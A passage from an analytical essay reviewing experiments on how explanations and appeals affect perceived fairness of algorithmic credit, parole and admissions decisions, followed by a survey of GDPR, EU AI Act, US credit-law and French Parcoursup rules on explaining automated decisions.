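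Perceived procedural fairness was also the better predictor of overall fairness, with a coefficient of 0.87 against 0.27 for informational fairness. This supports the view that a real power to contest matters most, but the support is weaker in detail. Contestation had by far its largest effect, 0.46, on the question about correcting mistakes, and people who have just read that Kim can appeal will naturally say so when asked.

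The ratings for voice were much lower, averaging −1.84 without an appeal, −0.81 when Kim could add information, and −0.65 when a new person would review the case. Ratings of Kim's influence over the result also stayed below zero. Participants thought an appeal helped, but they still didn't think Kim had much of a say. Many wanted a chance to discuss the case with someone at the bank. In their later interviews about holiday rentals, Yurrita and colleagues similarly found that people wanted help understanding a decision as well as a way to object to it.

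Yurrita and colleagues tested whether an appeal seems procedurally fairer when it comes with an explanation, and found moderate to strong evidence that it does not. Kaminski and Urban's claim that contestation is meaningless without an explanation would suggest otherwise. But the group without an explanation still knew what information the bank had used. The experiment also tested only how an appeal looks to a reader. Nobody had to write one, which is when not knowing the grounds for a decision would cause trouble.

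It may also be reasonable that human oversight had no effect. In the story, the employee sees a case only when the system has low confidence. If a stranger's default made the system very confident that Kim would not repay, no one would check the file. On the other hand, 39 participants thought using an algorithm helped remove human bias. People who believe this may rate a biased system as fair, whatever the bank tells them.

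### The same decision in different words

Earlier work had found that the style of an explanation can matter, though not consistently. In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) invented cases in which an automated system refused someone a loan or a promotion, charged them more for car insurance, or froze their bank account. They compared four kinds of explanation. Each explanation gave either the influence of each input, the changes that would have altered the result, the most similar past case, or statistics about people in the same demographic groups. The study measured perceived fairness, as the study of Kim's loan did.

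When 325 people each saw one style of explanation, or none, the style made little difference to most of their answers. Another 65 people saw all four styles applied to the same refused customer and rated them differently. Explanations that cited a similar past case did worst, especially compared with those that listed changes that would have helped.

In one of their cases, Sarah, who is 35, doesn't qualify for the cheapest car insurance. The insurer tells her that Claire, a 38-year-old with a similar driving record, had an accident the following year. This sounds like a poor reason to charge Sarah more, but the system had learned from thousands of drivers, and Claire was only an example. The explanation made the process look less sound than it was, so a low fairness rating may reflect the explanation rather than the insurer's process.

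In a lab study with 19 people, Binns and colleagues also found that some participants thought it was wrong in itself to judge a person by what similar people had done. No style of explanation could answer this objection. An applicant who holds this view will not find a bank's refusal fairer when the bank describes its statistics more clearly.

Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, tested a nearly empty explanation. They showed 4,250 people in Germany letters from public authorities about a refugee's request to move, a child's daycare place and a university application. Each letter either was signed by an official or stated that the decision was fully automated, and each gave one of four kinds of reason, or none. Participants rated the fairness of the result and of the applicant's treatment from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged the two ratings.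 The table paraphrases the daycare letters and shows how much each kind of reason added to the average rating across all three scenarios, compared with giving no reason.

| Kind of reason | What the parent learned | Human decision | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | The authority followed the applicable regulations | +0.39 | +0.30 |
| General rule | Places depend on capacity at the chosen centres | +0.34 | +0.48 |
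| Counterfactual | She might have got an offer if she had considered centres further away | +0.74 | +1.10 |
| Cause | The centres she chose had no places left | +0.82 | +1.22 |

Participants rated automated decisions as less fair than human ones, but the difference was much smaller when the decision letter gave reasons specific to the person. It was about 0.2 points when the letter gave a cause or a counterfactual, and more than 0.47 points with any of the other letters.

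The result in the top row of the table is troubling. The sentence made the decision seem fairer even though it gives the parent no information about her case, since public authorities always have to follow the applicable regulations. For university admissions decided by a person, it increased perceived fairness more than stating the general rule did, and about as much as giving an individual reason.

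Individual reasons usually got much higher ratings than the empty one, so people do respond to content. But participants had no way to check whether the reasons were true. If the authority had falsely told the parent that the centres were full, the letter would have been the same, and participants would presumably have given it the same rating.

### Dividing food with an algorithm

The participants in those studies judged what happened to somebody else. Lee and colleagues ran an experiment in which people had a small stake of their own. In groups of two to seven, 71 people used an algorithm to divide snacks and drinks worth $1 to $5 each, which they took home. Everyone first stated how much they wanted each item. They then rated the fairness of the division three times: after seeing the result, after seeing an explanation, and after a chance to change the result together.

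The explanation had two parts. One described how the algorithm worked, which didn't by itself persuade people that the result was fair. The other was a table of everyone's preferences and what each person got, which raised some fairness ratings and lowered others. One woman had received more than she expected and wondered whether the other person had given her the items because she was a woman. The table showed that the other person only wanted certain things, so she no longer thought the division was unfair. But some people who had got their first choice lowered their ratings when they saw that others had done worse.

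This looks more like the detailed letter in the example of the two banks than the vague one. People changed their minds according to what they learned, some even though the result had favoured them. But this isn't a clean test of detection, because the group had no agreed standard for a fair division. The algorithm multiplied the values people placed on their own shares and chose the division with the highest product. If one division gives two people 60 points each and another gives them 90 and 45, the algorithm chooses the second, because 90 × 45 is 4,050 and 60 × 60 is 3,600. Someone who thinks equality matters most can understand this fully and still object to it.

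After the groups had a chance to change the division, they all thought it was fair, though only 22% of them had changed anything. Many had tried other divisions and found that they couldn't improve on the original, which is a good reason to accept it. Participants in Kim's study could appeal, but they couldn't test alternatives in this way. A feeling of control may also have made the division seem fairer, but Lee and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement came from control, because group members also talked to each other at that stage, and it always came last.

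The explanation also made some people less willing to object. Seven participants found it hard to express dissatisfaction because their complaints seemed inconsistent with the numbers. One felt unable to complain about not getting what she wanted because everyone could see that she had received her second choice. Twelve blamed unsatisfactory results on the preferences people had entered rather than on the algorithm. Lee and colleagues warn against treating these small interview counts as estimates of how common such reactions are, but the interviews show how an accurate explanation can discourage a complaint without answering it.

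### Noticing a model that fails only Black men

In 2019, Dodge and colleagues studied whether explanations help people notice unfairness. Starke and colleagues report that, in this study, showing similar cases or the changes that would alter a result was better at exposing unfair differences between cases, but listing the influence of each input or giving demographic statistics made people more confident that they understood the model and led them to rate it as fairer. An explanation that exposes unfairness ought to lower the rating of an unfair system, so the low ratings for similar cases do not necessarily mean that they are poor explanations.

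Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, gave people a plainly unfair model that predicted whether law graduates would pass the bar exam, which they need to pass to practise law. The model's only rule was that Black men fail and everyone else passes. It was right 93.7% of the time, less often than if it had predicted a pass for everyone (94.8%), because most of the Black men in the data had passed.

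The 83 participants each saw eight candidates and the model's predictions. One group got only basic information about where the model came from. A second also saw statistics about its accuracy. A third saw those statistics, charts of the candidate's grades and other characteristics, and short profiles of three similar candidates with their real exam results. All of this was true, but none of it revealed that the model used only race and gender. The similar candidates' real results made the rule harder to notice, because they included Black men who had passed.

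People who saw all the information agreed with the model 83% of the time, compared with 70% in the other two groups. Their average trust score was 25.3, compared with 16.8 for the group with the least information. On a scale from 1 to 7, the group with the least information rated the model's fairness with respect to race at 3.9, while the other two groups rated it at 4.8. The groups did not differ significantly on the questions about gender, general bias or ethics.

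People who saw more information were also worse at detecting problems. In the group with the least information, 12 of 28 people mentioned a problem with race or gender, and fewer did so in the other groups. Nobody in any group worked out the whole rule.

The experiment doesn't show that all explanations have this effect, because no participant saw one that described what the model was doing. A list of SHAP shares would have given all the weight to race and gender. Defenders of explanation can fairly object that Correll and colleagues tested material that didn't explain the model. But a law school that wanted to defend this model could send the same material and call it an explanation, without including any false statements. Bordt and colleagues' worry about who chooses the explanation applies here.

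Those 12 people could notice the problem with so little information because they had seen eight candidates and the prediction for each, which let them compare how the model treated different people. A refused applicant normally sees only her own result. The experiment fits Stewart's argument that people need evidence, because the comparison was more useful than any of the extra material.

### Warning the person who decides

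An explanation might also make decisions fairer by changing what the decision-maker does. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, tested this with 48 people with no special expertise, who read profiles of offenders and decided whether to grant parole. Each person decided some cases alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with a recommendation plus a picture of how biased the AI might be with regard to ethnicity.

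The researchers based the profiles on real American records, but copied each criminal history so that it appeared equally often for Black and white men and women. For example, a man charged with battery who had no earlier convictions had counterparts in the other groups with the same record. If participants granted parole less often to one group, the difference couldn't come from the offenders' histories. The experiment therefore measured actual fairness, at least in how decisions were distributed.

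Participants showed significantly less sex and ethnic bias in their decisions with the warnings than when they decided alone. The warnings improved fairness only marginally compared with the recommendations by themselves. The researchers had balanced those recommendations, so good advice could account for much of the benefit.

The warnings were also simulated, with a random number generator setting the amount of bias they displayed. Half showed a low-bias model and half a high-bias one. Participants therefore couldn't have used them to find and correct a real fault in the AI. Perhaps the warnings reminded participants to watch for their own prejudices. That would be useful to a parole board or a loan officer, but an occasional reminder about bias might work as well without any explanation of the model.

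### Invented cases and welcome results

People often think a decision is fairer when it goes their way. Esch, Fares and colleagues, in *AI-Based Decision Making*, told 329 people that either an AI or a human lecturer had allocated university course topics, although the process was identical. Their perceptions depended on whether the result was favourable, not on who they thought had made the decision. Two studies reviewed by Starke and colleagues also found that people rated an algorithm as fairer when they benefited from it. In one of them, this was true of less educated people, while the ratings of more educated people stayed stable.

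This effect is a problem for any experiment that relies on ratings. If a bank approves more loans at the same time as it rewrites its letters, its customers may say the process has become fairer even if the letters made no difference. Yurrita and colleagues tried to limit the problem by telling everyone the same story about a third person. But they acknowledge that people might have reacted differently if a bank had refused their own loan application. An angry applicant may reject an explanation that a paid participant finds adequate, or she may read it more carefully and find a mistake.

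The volunteers are also not typical of the people scoring systems affect. In the experiment about Kim, 60% had at least a bachelor's degree. Henning and Langenbach did better by matching their sample to the German population for age, gender and education. Of the 39 studies that Starke and colleagues reviewed, 23 took place in the United States, and nearly all the data came from Western democracies.

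The wider literature is inconclusive. Starke and colleagues describe one study in which transparency made algorithms seem fairer and another in which different degrees of transparency had no significant effect. The later experiments support the narrower conclusion that giving people reasons about an individual case usually improves their opinion of the decision, but they don't show that it helps people judge the decision any better.

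None of these experiments followed a wrong decision through an appeal to see whether anyone corrected it. The groups dividing food could change a real result by agreeing among themselves, so they didn't have to persuade an organisation that had already refused them and might prefer not to reopen the case.

### When fewer people complain

Perceived fairness affects what people do next. Starke and colleagues report a survey by Marcinkowski and colleagues about algorithms in university admissions. Students who thought the process and its results were fair were less inclined to protest. In another study, people who felt that an automated hiring system had treated them badly were more likely to consider legal action. Organisations will welcome fewer protests and lawsuits, but some of the people who decide not to challenge a decision may have had good grounds to do so.

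Suppose a bank refuses 1,000 people, 900 correctly and 100 by mistake. At first, a fifth of each group complains, so the bank receives 200 complaints, of which 20 are justified. If it sends a soothing letter that halves the complaints in both groups, it receives 100, of which 10 are justified. If it instead sends people the relevant entries from their files and the reasons for the decision, perhaps only 45 of the 900 people it refused correctly will complain, along with 55 of the 100 it refused by mistake. The total is 100 with either letter, so the bank's managers would see the same improvement, although the second letter lets more than five times as many people challenge a mistake.

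People who regard explanation as the first step toward a fair process argue that people need grounds to check a decision. They can therefore welcome higher fairness ratings only if the ratings come from something like the second letter. The experiments on Kim's loan and the German authorities didn't ask anyone to check a decision, so the results support this argument less than the rise in ratings might suggest, though they don't count against it.

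Those who think people are owed a justification have a similar problem. The sentence about applicable regulations has the form of a justification because it appeals to a norm, and people gave the authority credit for it even though it named no rule. Tajouri and colleagues want reasons that a person could accept after proper deliberation. Ratings collected a few minutes after someone reads a letter can't show whether that person would still accept the reasons after such deliberation.

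The chance to contest a decision also raises perceived fairness, so appeals can reassure people too. Participants never learned what happened to Kim's appeal, so a bank that rejected every appeal without reading it could have described its procedure in the same words and received the same ratings. People who think fairness depends on being able to contest decisions should therefore care much more about how many wrong decisions an appeals process reverses than about how reassuring it sounds.

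These experiments give some support to sceptics about explanation, who argued that a bank can choose among several true explanations. Some of those explanations appear to make people think better of an unfair model. But this is a reason to test explanations differently, and the test wouldn't be hard to design. A bank could mix files containing known mistakes with correct ones, ask volunteers to act as the refused applicants, and give different volunteers different explanations in their refusal letters. It would then count how many mistakes the volunteers challenged, how many correct decisions they challenged, and how many mistakes the bank's reviewers corrected.

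## What European and American law requires to be explained

European and American law both set a minimum for what a bank must tell an applicant it refuses, so the bank can't freely choose a soothing letter over a detailed one. How much that minimum helps the applicant depends on what the bank has to disclose and on whether an algorithm's recommendation triggers the duty. If a law covers only fully automated decisions, a bank may be able to avoid it by having an officer sign each refusal.

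### Three provisions of the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, deals with automated decisions mainly in Articles 15 and 22 and Recital 71. A recital is an introductory paragraph that helps courts interpret the articles but creates no duties by itself.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must contain suitable safeguards.

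Under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, people can ask whether an organisation makes automated decisions about them. If it does, they can get "meaningful information about the logic involved" and be told the significance and likely consequences of those decisions for them.

Recital 71 adds that people should be able to obtain an explanation of the decision. Article 22 doesn't mention an explanation, so it was long unclear whether anyone could enforce this. Under the recital, organisations should also use appropriate statistical methods, correct inaccurate data and prevent discriminatory effects.

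Some GDPR rights apply whether or not a decision was automated. People can ask for a copy of their personal data and have mistakes corrected. The loan applicant can therefore find the stranger's default on her record and have it removed, even if a loan officer spent an hour considering her case. But these rights only let her correct the record. To have the loan decision reconsidered, she needs Article 22 or a bank that is willing to review it.

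### When a score counts as a decision

SCHUFA is a private German company that scores people's creditworthiness and sells the scores to lenders and other businesses. The CJEU case *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) began when a lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but refused to disclose the factors or their weights, which it called trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

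OQ complained to the data protection authority of the state of Hesse in October 2018, lost, and went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretations of EU law bind national courts, whether producing a score could itself be a decision under Article 22. The case was the CJEU's first opportunity to interpret Article 22, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023).

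The CJEU considered three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have serious effects. The GDPR doesn't define "decision", but under Recital 71 a decision "may include a measure", and the CJEU held the term broad enough to cover a calculated probability that someone will repay. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA calculated the score automatically. As for the effects, the Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse the loan "in almost all cases" when the score is too low. The CJEU therefore held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it.

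The best argument for this reading is that a narrower one could leave applicants without an explanation. If only the bank made the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its logic. The bank would have to explain it but generally couldn't, because SCHUFA doesn't share the details. Explanation methods face the same difficulty when scores pass from one firm to another, and here the CJEU places the duty on the firm that has the information.

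On Tsoukiàs's definition, SCHUFA produced a recommendation and the bank made the decision. The CJEU's definition has a different purpose, which is to prevent the firm that largely determined the result from calling its work mere preparation. It still allows that the bank decided something too, and it doesn't relieve the loan officer of responsibility.

The CJEU did not specify exactly how heavily a bank must rely on a score for the judgment to apply. Suppose two banks each receive 1,000 scores below their threshold. The first refuses 990 of these applicants. The second has officers speak to all of them and refuses 600. The judgment clearly covers the scores sent to the first bank and may well not cover those sent to the second, but the CJEU set no numerical cutoff between the two. The second bank's applicants get a better process, but the 600 it refuses may have a weaker claim to an explanation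 of the score that counted against them.

It is also uncertain how far the reasoning applies when a bank calculates its own score and passes it to its own officer. There is no second firm, so the bank has all the information and the gap doesn't arise. But the CJEU also worried about organisations circumventing Article 22, and a bank could easily do that by having an officer sign every refusal without reading it. The applicant has a good argument that Article 22 still applies despite such a signature, but she would have to show how the bank's officers usually behave, which only the bank knows.

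If scoring is an automated decision, Article 22 prohibits it unless an exception applies. The CJEU treats this as a prohibition in principle, so it binds the agency even if nobody invokes it. German law seemed to offer an exception, but the Wiesbaden court doubted that the law was adequate because it regulated the use of scores and not their production. According to the law firm Michalsons, the CJEU sent the case back to the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law permits such scoring.

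The German statute also gives an example of a legal duty of justification. It allowed scoring only with data that were demonstrably relevant under a scientifically recognised statistical method, and never with addresses alone. An agency could count an unpaid debt only in certain circumstances, for example after a final court judgment. It could also count a debt that the debtor had not disputed if the creditor had sent two written reminders, the first at least four weeks before the agency used the debt, and had warned the debtor that a credit agency might learn of it. Such rules provide the outside standard that Henin and Le Métayer want, and they protect even people who never ask for an explanation.

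### What a company has to explain

In the second case, a mobile phone operator refused a woman, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her as not creditworthy. According to the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the information the agency later gave her indicated that she had very good credit. The agency explained only that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting".

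In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled that this was not meaningful information. The ruling was final, but the agency provided nothing more, and the Vienna city authorities refused to enforce it because they thought the agency had already done enough. CK went to court again. The Vienna administrative court appointed an expert, who said the agency should disclose at least four things:

- the personal data it had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex
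- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value it had assigned to her for each factor
- the intervals within which different entries receive the same value

Knowing the intervals lets people check how an agency classified them. If an agency discloses that it gives 10 points to everyone aged 18 to 25 and 20 points to everyone aged 26 to 40, a woman of 26 can check that it put her in the right band. The expert also wanted the agency to provide scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could test whether the information was true.

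The CJEU did not adopt this list. It noted that the word for "meaningful" suggests useful information in some of the EU's languages and relevant or important information in others, while the English and German can also suggest information that is easy to understand. The CJEU treated these meanings as complementary and held that a person can require a concise, intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach a specific result. Citing Recital 71, it described this as a genuine right to an explanation.

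A company cannot meet its duty to explain a decision by giving only a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, because most people could not understand either. The duty applies even when the system is complicated. The CJEU suggested that the Vienna court might accept a counterfactual explanation, which describes how far different personal data would have changed the result.

The words "actually applied" rule out a plausible explanation that a second system writes afterwards without regard to how the first reached its result. They also rule out the agency's remark about equal weighting if its real assessment used different weights. The CJEU added that CK could obtain the real profile, and that the agency would have to explain why it differed from the one she had received.

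The judgment is less helpful to someone who wants to check the calculation. The Houston teachers needed the data and the procedure in enough detail to reproduce a score, and CK's expert wanted much the same for her. Under the CJEU's ruling, people can verify their data through the ordinary right of access and must receive an intelligible account of the procedure, but that account doesn't necessarily include the formula. A company could give CK a clear but false explanation, and she might have nothing to test it against. In her case, the falsehood was easy to suspect only because the operator had refused her for bad credit and the agency then told her that her credit was good.

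Its suggestion about counterfactuals also lets the company choose which of many true statements to give, so an applicant should ask for her data as well as the explanation.

The CJEU's reasoning is nonetheless the clearest legal support for the first-step argument. The court held that the information is mainly meant to let people express their view and contest the decision, and that these rights would not fully protect someone who couldn't first understand the reasons for the decision. This is close to Kaminski and Urban's view that explanation should serve contestation.

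### Who sees a trade secret

Dun & Bradstreet, like SCHUFA, argued that its methods were trade secrets. EU law protects information as a trade secret if it is secret, if it has commercial value because it is secret, and if its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Under the GDPR, access to personal data should not harm other people's rights, including trade secrets, but protecting those rights must not result in a refusal to provide any information at all.

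Under the CJEU's ruling, a company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the material to the data protection authority or the court. That body weighs the interests in the particular case and decides how much the person requesting the explanation may see. Austrian law had generally excluded access whenever it would compromise a business secret, and the CJEU held that member states may not decide the outcome in advance like this.

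Suppose an agency's formula has 30 factors. A judge could read all of it, confirm that the agency had applied it correctly, and tell the applicant which factors hurt her most without revealing their exact weights. The judge would then decide what stays secret, rather than the agency, which benefits from secrecy. This would also give an outsider access to the system, as sceptics about explanation ask, although the judge may need an expert to understand what the agency hands over.

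The weakness is that few people would pursue a €10 phone contract for as long as this case took. More than five years passed between the final Austrian ruling and the CJEU's judgment, and the case then went back to the court in Vienna to determine what the agency had to do.

### Does the GDPR already grant what-if access?

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that EU law already gives people much of the evidence their theorems require. They concede that the right to contest is, in Kaminski and Urban's phrase, "barely articulated" in the GDPR, but they find four entitlements in it. A person needs her input data to correct errors, which organisations should do under Recital 71. Her right to express her point of view lets her submit facts the model never used. They also argue that a right to an explanation isn't limited to existing explanation methods, so it may include the chance to run the model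 on other inputs. It may also include being told how much the results of equally good models differ for her, partly because organisations must minimise errors.

These claims differ greatly in strength. The claim about input data is sound, since people have a right to a copy of their data in any case. The one about new evidence is nearly as strong for decisions that Article 22 covers, because a right to express a point of view would mean little if the organisation could disregard what the person said, even though it doesn't have to be persuaded.

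What-if access is harder to find in the law. The CJEU had an expert's list that would have let CK recalculate her own score, but it asked for a concise explanation instead. It also indicated that explaining how different data would have changed the result could be enough, and the judgment doesn't require the company to let her choose the changes. But the CJEU offered this only as one thing the Vienna court might find sufficient, so a lawyer could still argue that if the company picks a single unhelpful counterfactual, the information is useful for contesting the decision only if the applicant can choose the test.

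The claim about disagreement between models is the weakest. The right covers the procedure the organisation actually applied, which does not include the other 99 models a bank might have trained. Recital 71 does ask for appropriate statistical procedures, and a regulator might decide that these include checking how stable a result is. But that would be a duty to build the system carefully, not to report the check to each applicant.

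Freiesleben and colleagues also consider practical objections. Training many comparable models costs money, and each would have to meet fairness standards. Access to the model might expose proprietary information, and replying to every new piece of evidence takes staff time. They answer that the right to contest is meaningless without such evidence, and that an organisation unable to provide it should perhaps not automate the decision. This is a good argument about what the law ought to require, but it is less convincing as a reading of the present law. In particular, they claim that explanation methods alone cannot satisfy the GDPR, whereas the CJEU has suggested that a counterfactual sometimes could.

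### The AI Act's right to explanation

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* sets a lower threshold. It covers decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk AI system, even if they aren't based "solely" on that output. A lender must therefore still explain its decision if a loan officer considered the case carefully before signing. The article applies to the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, except those used in critical infrastructure. These include systems that assess creditworthiness, select job candidates or determine admission to education.

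The decision must have legal effects on the person or affect her to a similarly significant degree, and she must consider that effect harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the organisation using the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the "main elements of the decision taken". The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so a fully automated refusal would still normally fall under the GDPR.

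An adequate answer to the loan applicant might be: "Our model put your risk of default at 0.8, mainly because of two recent defaults. We normally refuse at 0.6, and the officer saw no reason to make an exception." This includes the threshold and the officer's part in the decision, which a list of SHAP shares leaves out. Article 86 entitles her to an explanation but not to have anyone reconsider the refusal, so she would have to look elsewhere for a right to appeal.

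The right to an explanation has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the date given in an annotated copy of *Article 86* from before the EU amended the Act that year. The amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI (available on EUR-Lex), postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. It also gives suppliers of existing generative AI systems until 2 December 2026 to comply with the duty to mark their output. It does not amend Article 86, which is in another chapter. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* and Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* both confirm that provisions the Omnibus doesn't postpone keep their dates.

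Article 86 may be of little use to people for some time, because it depends on rules that the Omnibus postponed. One of these rules classifies systems as high-risk. A bank could argue that no system legally has that status until December 2027. An applicant could answer that Article 86 refers to systems "listed in Annex III", and that the list already exists.

A second difficulty is the exemption for older systems. Under the wording published on EUR-Lex, if a high-risk system was on the market or in service before the postponed date, the Act applies to its suppliers and users only if its design later changes significantly. If this is read literally, a bank that introduces a scoring system in March 2027 and leaves it unchanged would owe no explanation under Article 86, while a bank that introduces one in January 2028 would. Suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities must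 comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. No court has yet decided whether the exemption covers the right to an explanation.

People may also not know that they have anything to ask about. Article 26(11) of the Act requires organisations to tell people when they use a listed system to make or assist a decision about them. This requirement is in the postponed sections of Chapter III, and Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* records that the May 2026 agreement set new dates for it. People will therefore have the right to request an explanation for more than a year before organisations must give the notice that would prompt them to use it. A person can complain to a national market surveillance authority, but the Future of Privacy Forum found in the summer of 2026 that several member states had not yet appointed one.

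The Commission's wider package also included a change to Article 22 of the GDPR to make clear that it permits automated decisions that meet its conditions, even where a person could have decided instead. This would have weakened a possible objection that a bank with loan officers doesn't need to automate refusals in order to make contracts. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) was a negotiating draft on this part of the package. In *The Digital Omnibus*, the digital rights network EDRi reports that a draft of the first compromise text had dropped the change to Article 22. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (June 2026) reported an agreement on the AI half of the package and described the two halves as having diverged sharply. The regulation that the EU adopted in July amends the AI Act and the rules on aviation and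 machinery, but leaves Article 22 unchanged.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Under American credit law, the duty to explain arises when a lender refuses credit, so it doesn't matter whether a score is itself a decision. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires the lender to give the applicant its reasons or tell her that she can ask for them, whether a model, an officer or both produced the refusal. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the statement to be specific and to give the principal reasons. The lender cannot say only that she failed to meet its internal standards or to reach the passing score on its scoring system.

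A letter to the applicant might therefore list "recent defaults" and "income insufficient for amount of credit requested". Unlike CK, she would learn this without having to go to court. But the official commentary allows lenders more than one way of picking the principal reasons, which leaves them much of the freedom that worries sceptics about explanation.

The duty to give reasons is the same however complicated the model is. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took this position in a 2022 circular, saying that lenders could not use an algorithm that prevented them from giving specific and accurate reasons. An agency can change its guidance or priorities, but the duty comes from the statute and the regulation. Applicants can also sue for actual losses and, in an individual case, up to $10,000 in punitive damages.

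A second statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, gives more help to an applicant whose credit report wrongly lists a stranger's default. If a lender refuses her partly because of a credit report, it must name the agency that supplied the report and disclose any credit score it used. She can then get a free copy of the report and dispute its contents, and the agency normally has 30 days to investigate. Together, the two laws give her the reasons for the refusal and a way to correct the evidence. Neither requires the lender to have a person reconsider her application, so she may have to correct the report and reapply.

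### A risk score in a criminal sentence

*State v. Loomis*, a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court case, shows how differently a court may treat a score when a judge has the final say. Prosecutors linked Eric Loomis to a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included high scores on all three scales of COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. The judge mentioned the scores when sentencing him to six years in prison, followed by five years of supervision.

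Loomis argued that he had a right to be sentenced on accurate information but couldn't check the scores, because the company kept the weights secret. The court replied that COMPAS relied on public records and his own questionnaire answers, which he could check, and that he could see and dispute the resulting scores. This reasoning gives a defendant a right to evidence about the inputs but no right to know how the scores are calculated from them.

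The court allowed judges to consider the scores, but not to use them to decide whether to send someone to prison or for how long. Judges must also state other factors that independently support the sentence. Reports containing the scores must carry written warnings, including that the company has not disclosed how it weighs the factors used to calculate them, that the scores describe groups of offenders and not a particular individual, and that some studies have raised questions about whether the tool rates minority offenders as higher risk more often than it should.

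The requirement that judges give reasons independent of the COMPAS scores is a duty to justify the sentence. It fits Muralidharan and Savulescu's view, since a sentence can be right however COMPAS produced its scores. But the stated reasons need not have influenced the sentence. A judge who has seen three high scores can sincerely cite the seriousness of the offence and the defendant's record, and nobody can rerun the hearing without the scores to find out whether the sentence would have been shorter.

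The secrecy is also harder to defend after *Dun & Bradstreet*. Neither Loomis nor the Wisconsin judge saw the weights, which the European procedure would at least have put before a court. Less than a year after *Loomis*, the judge in the Houston case treated secrecy as a much more serious problem, though the teachers could also learn much less from their own data than Loomis could from his.

### The duties side by side

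| | Trigger | Content | Recipient | Human review | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | A solely automated decision with serious effects, including a score on which another firm relies heavily | The personal data used, and the procedure and principles actually applied | The person affected; an authority or court if the company claims secrecy | Yes, with a right to be heard and to contest | Complaint to a data protection authority, or a court action, including for compensation |
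| AI Act, Article 86 | A decision based on the output of a listed high-risk system, even if a person takes it | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | The person affected | None | Complaint to a market surveillance authority |
| US credit law | A refusal of credit, automated or not | The specific principal reasons, and the source of any credit report | The applicant | None | Action by regulators, a lawsuit, or a dispute over the report |
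| *State v. Loomis* | A COMPAS score in a sentencing report | The inputs, the scores and written warnings, but not the weights | The judge and the defendant | A judge decides, and must give independent reasons | Appeal against the sentence |

Of the four, the GDPR comes closest to the view that fairness depends on a real power to contest, because only it gives a refused borrower a right to human intervention. It is also the one whose strongest protections a bank can most easily avoid by involving a person in the decision. The AI Act and American credit law still apply when a loan officer decides, but they require less. So an applicant in Europe whose officer really considered her case may receive an explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act and still have no right to a second opinion under either that act or the GDPR.

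## University admissions in France

French administrative law applies even when an algorithm only contributes to a decision, so a public body can't avoid the law by having an official sign the decision. As written, this goes further than the GDPR. But the French parliament made an exception for the ranking of university applicants, which affects hundreds of thousands of people a year.

Most applicants to French higher education use Parcoursup, a national platform that handled about 980,000 applicants to some 25,000 programmes in 2025. It replaced an older system, APB, in 2018. As Tajouri and colleagues recount, universities using APB often had to draw lots between equally good applicants for crowded subjects such as law and psychology. In December 2017 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, found that the lotteries had no legal basis. A March 2018 law required programmes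 to rank applicants instead. Applicants can now ask why someone else was ranked above them, a question that would make no sense under a lottery.

### The matching and the ranking

Applicants choose up to ten kinds of programme, without ranking them, and can apply for each kind at several universities. A commission in each programme then ranks its applicants from their files, without knowing where else they have applied. The platform adjusts the list slightly to meet minimum shares for scholarship holders and local applicants, then sends out offers starting from the top. Applicants can accept an offer, hold it while they wait for a better one, or decline it so that it goes to the next person on the list.

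Tajouri and colleagues identify this as the Gale–Shapley procedure, which produces a stable matching, meaning that no applicant and programme would both prefer each other to what they got. On Parcoursup, applicants carry out much of the procedure themselves by answering offers over about forty days.

The national procedure is public. The *8e rapport annuel au Parlement* (2026) of the Comité éthique et scientifique de Parcoursup et Mon Master, an independent committee that monitors the platform, describes the procedure's transparency as total. But *Mission flash sur Parcoursup* (Courbon and Gumbs, 2026), a parliamentary inquiry, found that the commissions that produce the local rankings generally use "local algorithms" to help pre-select applicants when they face hundreds or thousands of files. The rules in these algorithms are far from transparent and often go beyond the criteria that the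 platform displays.

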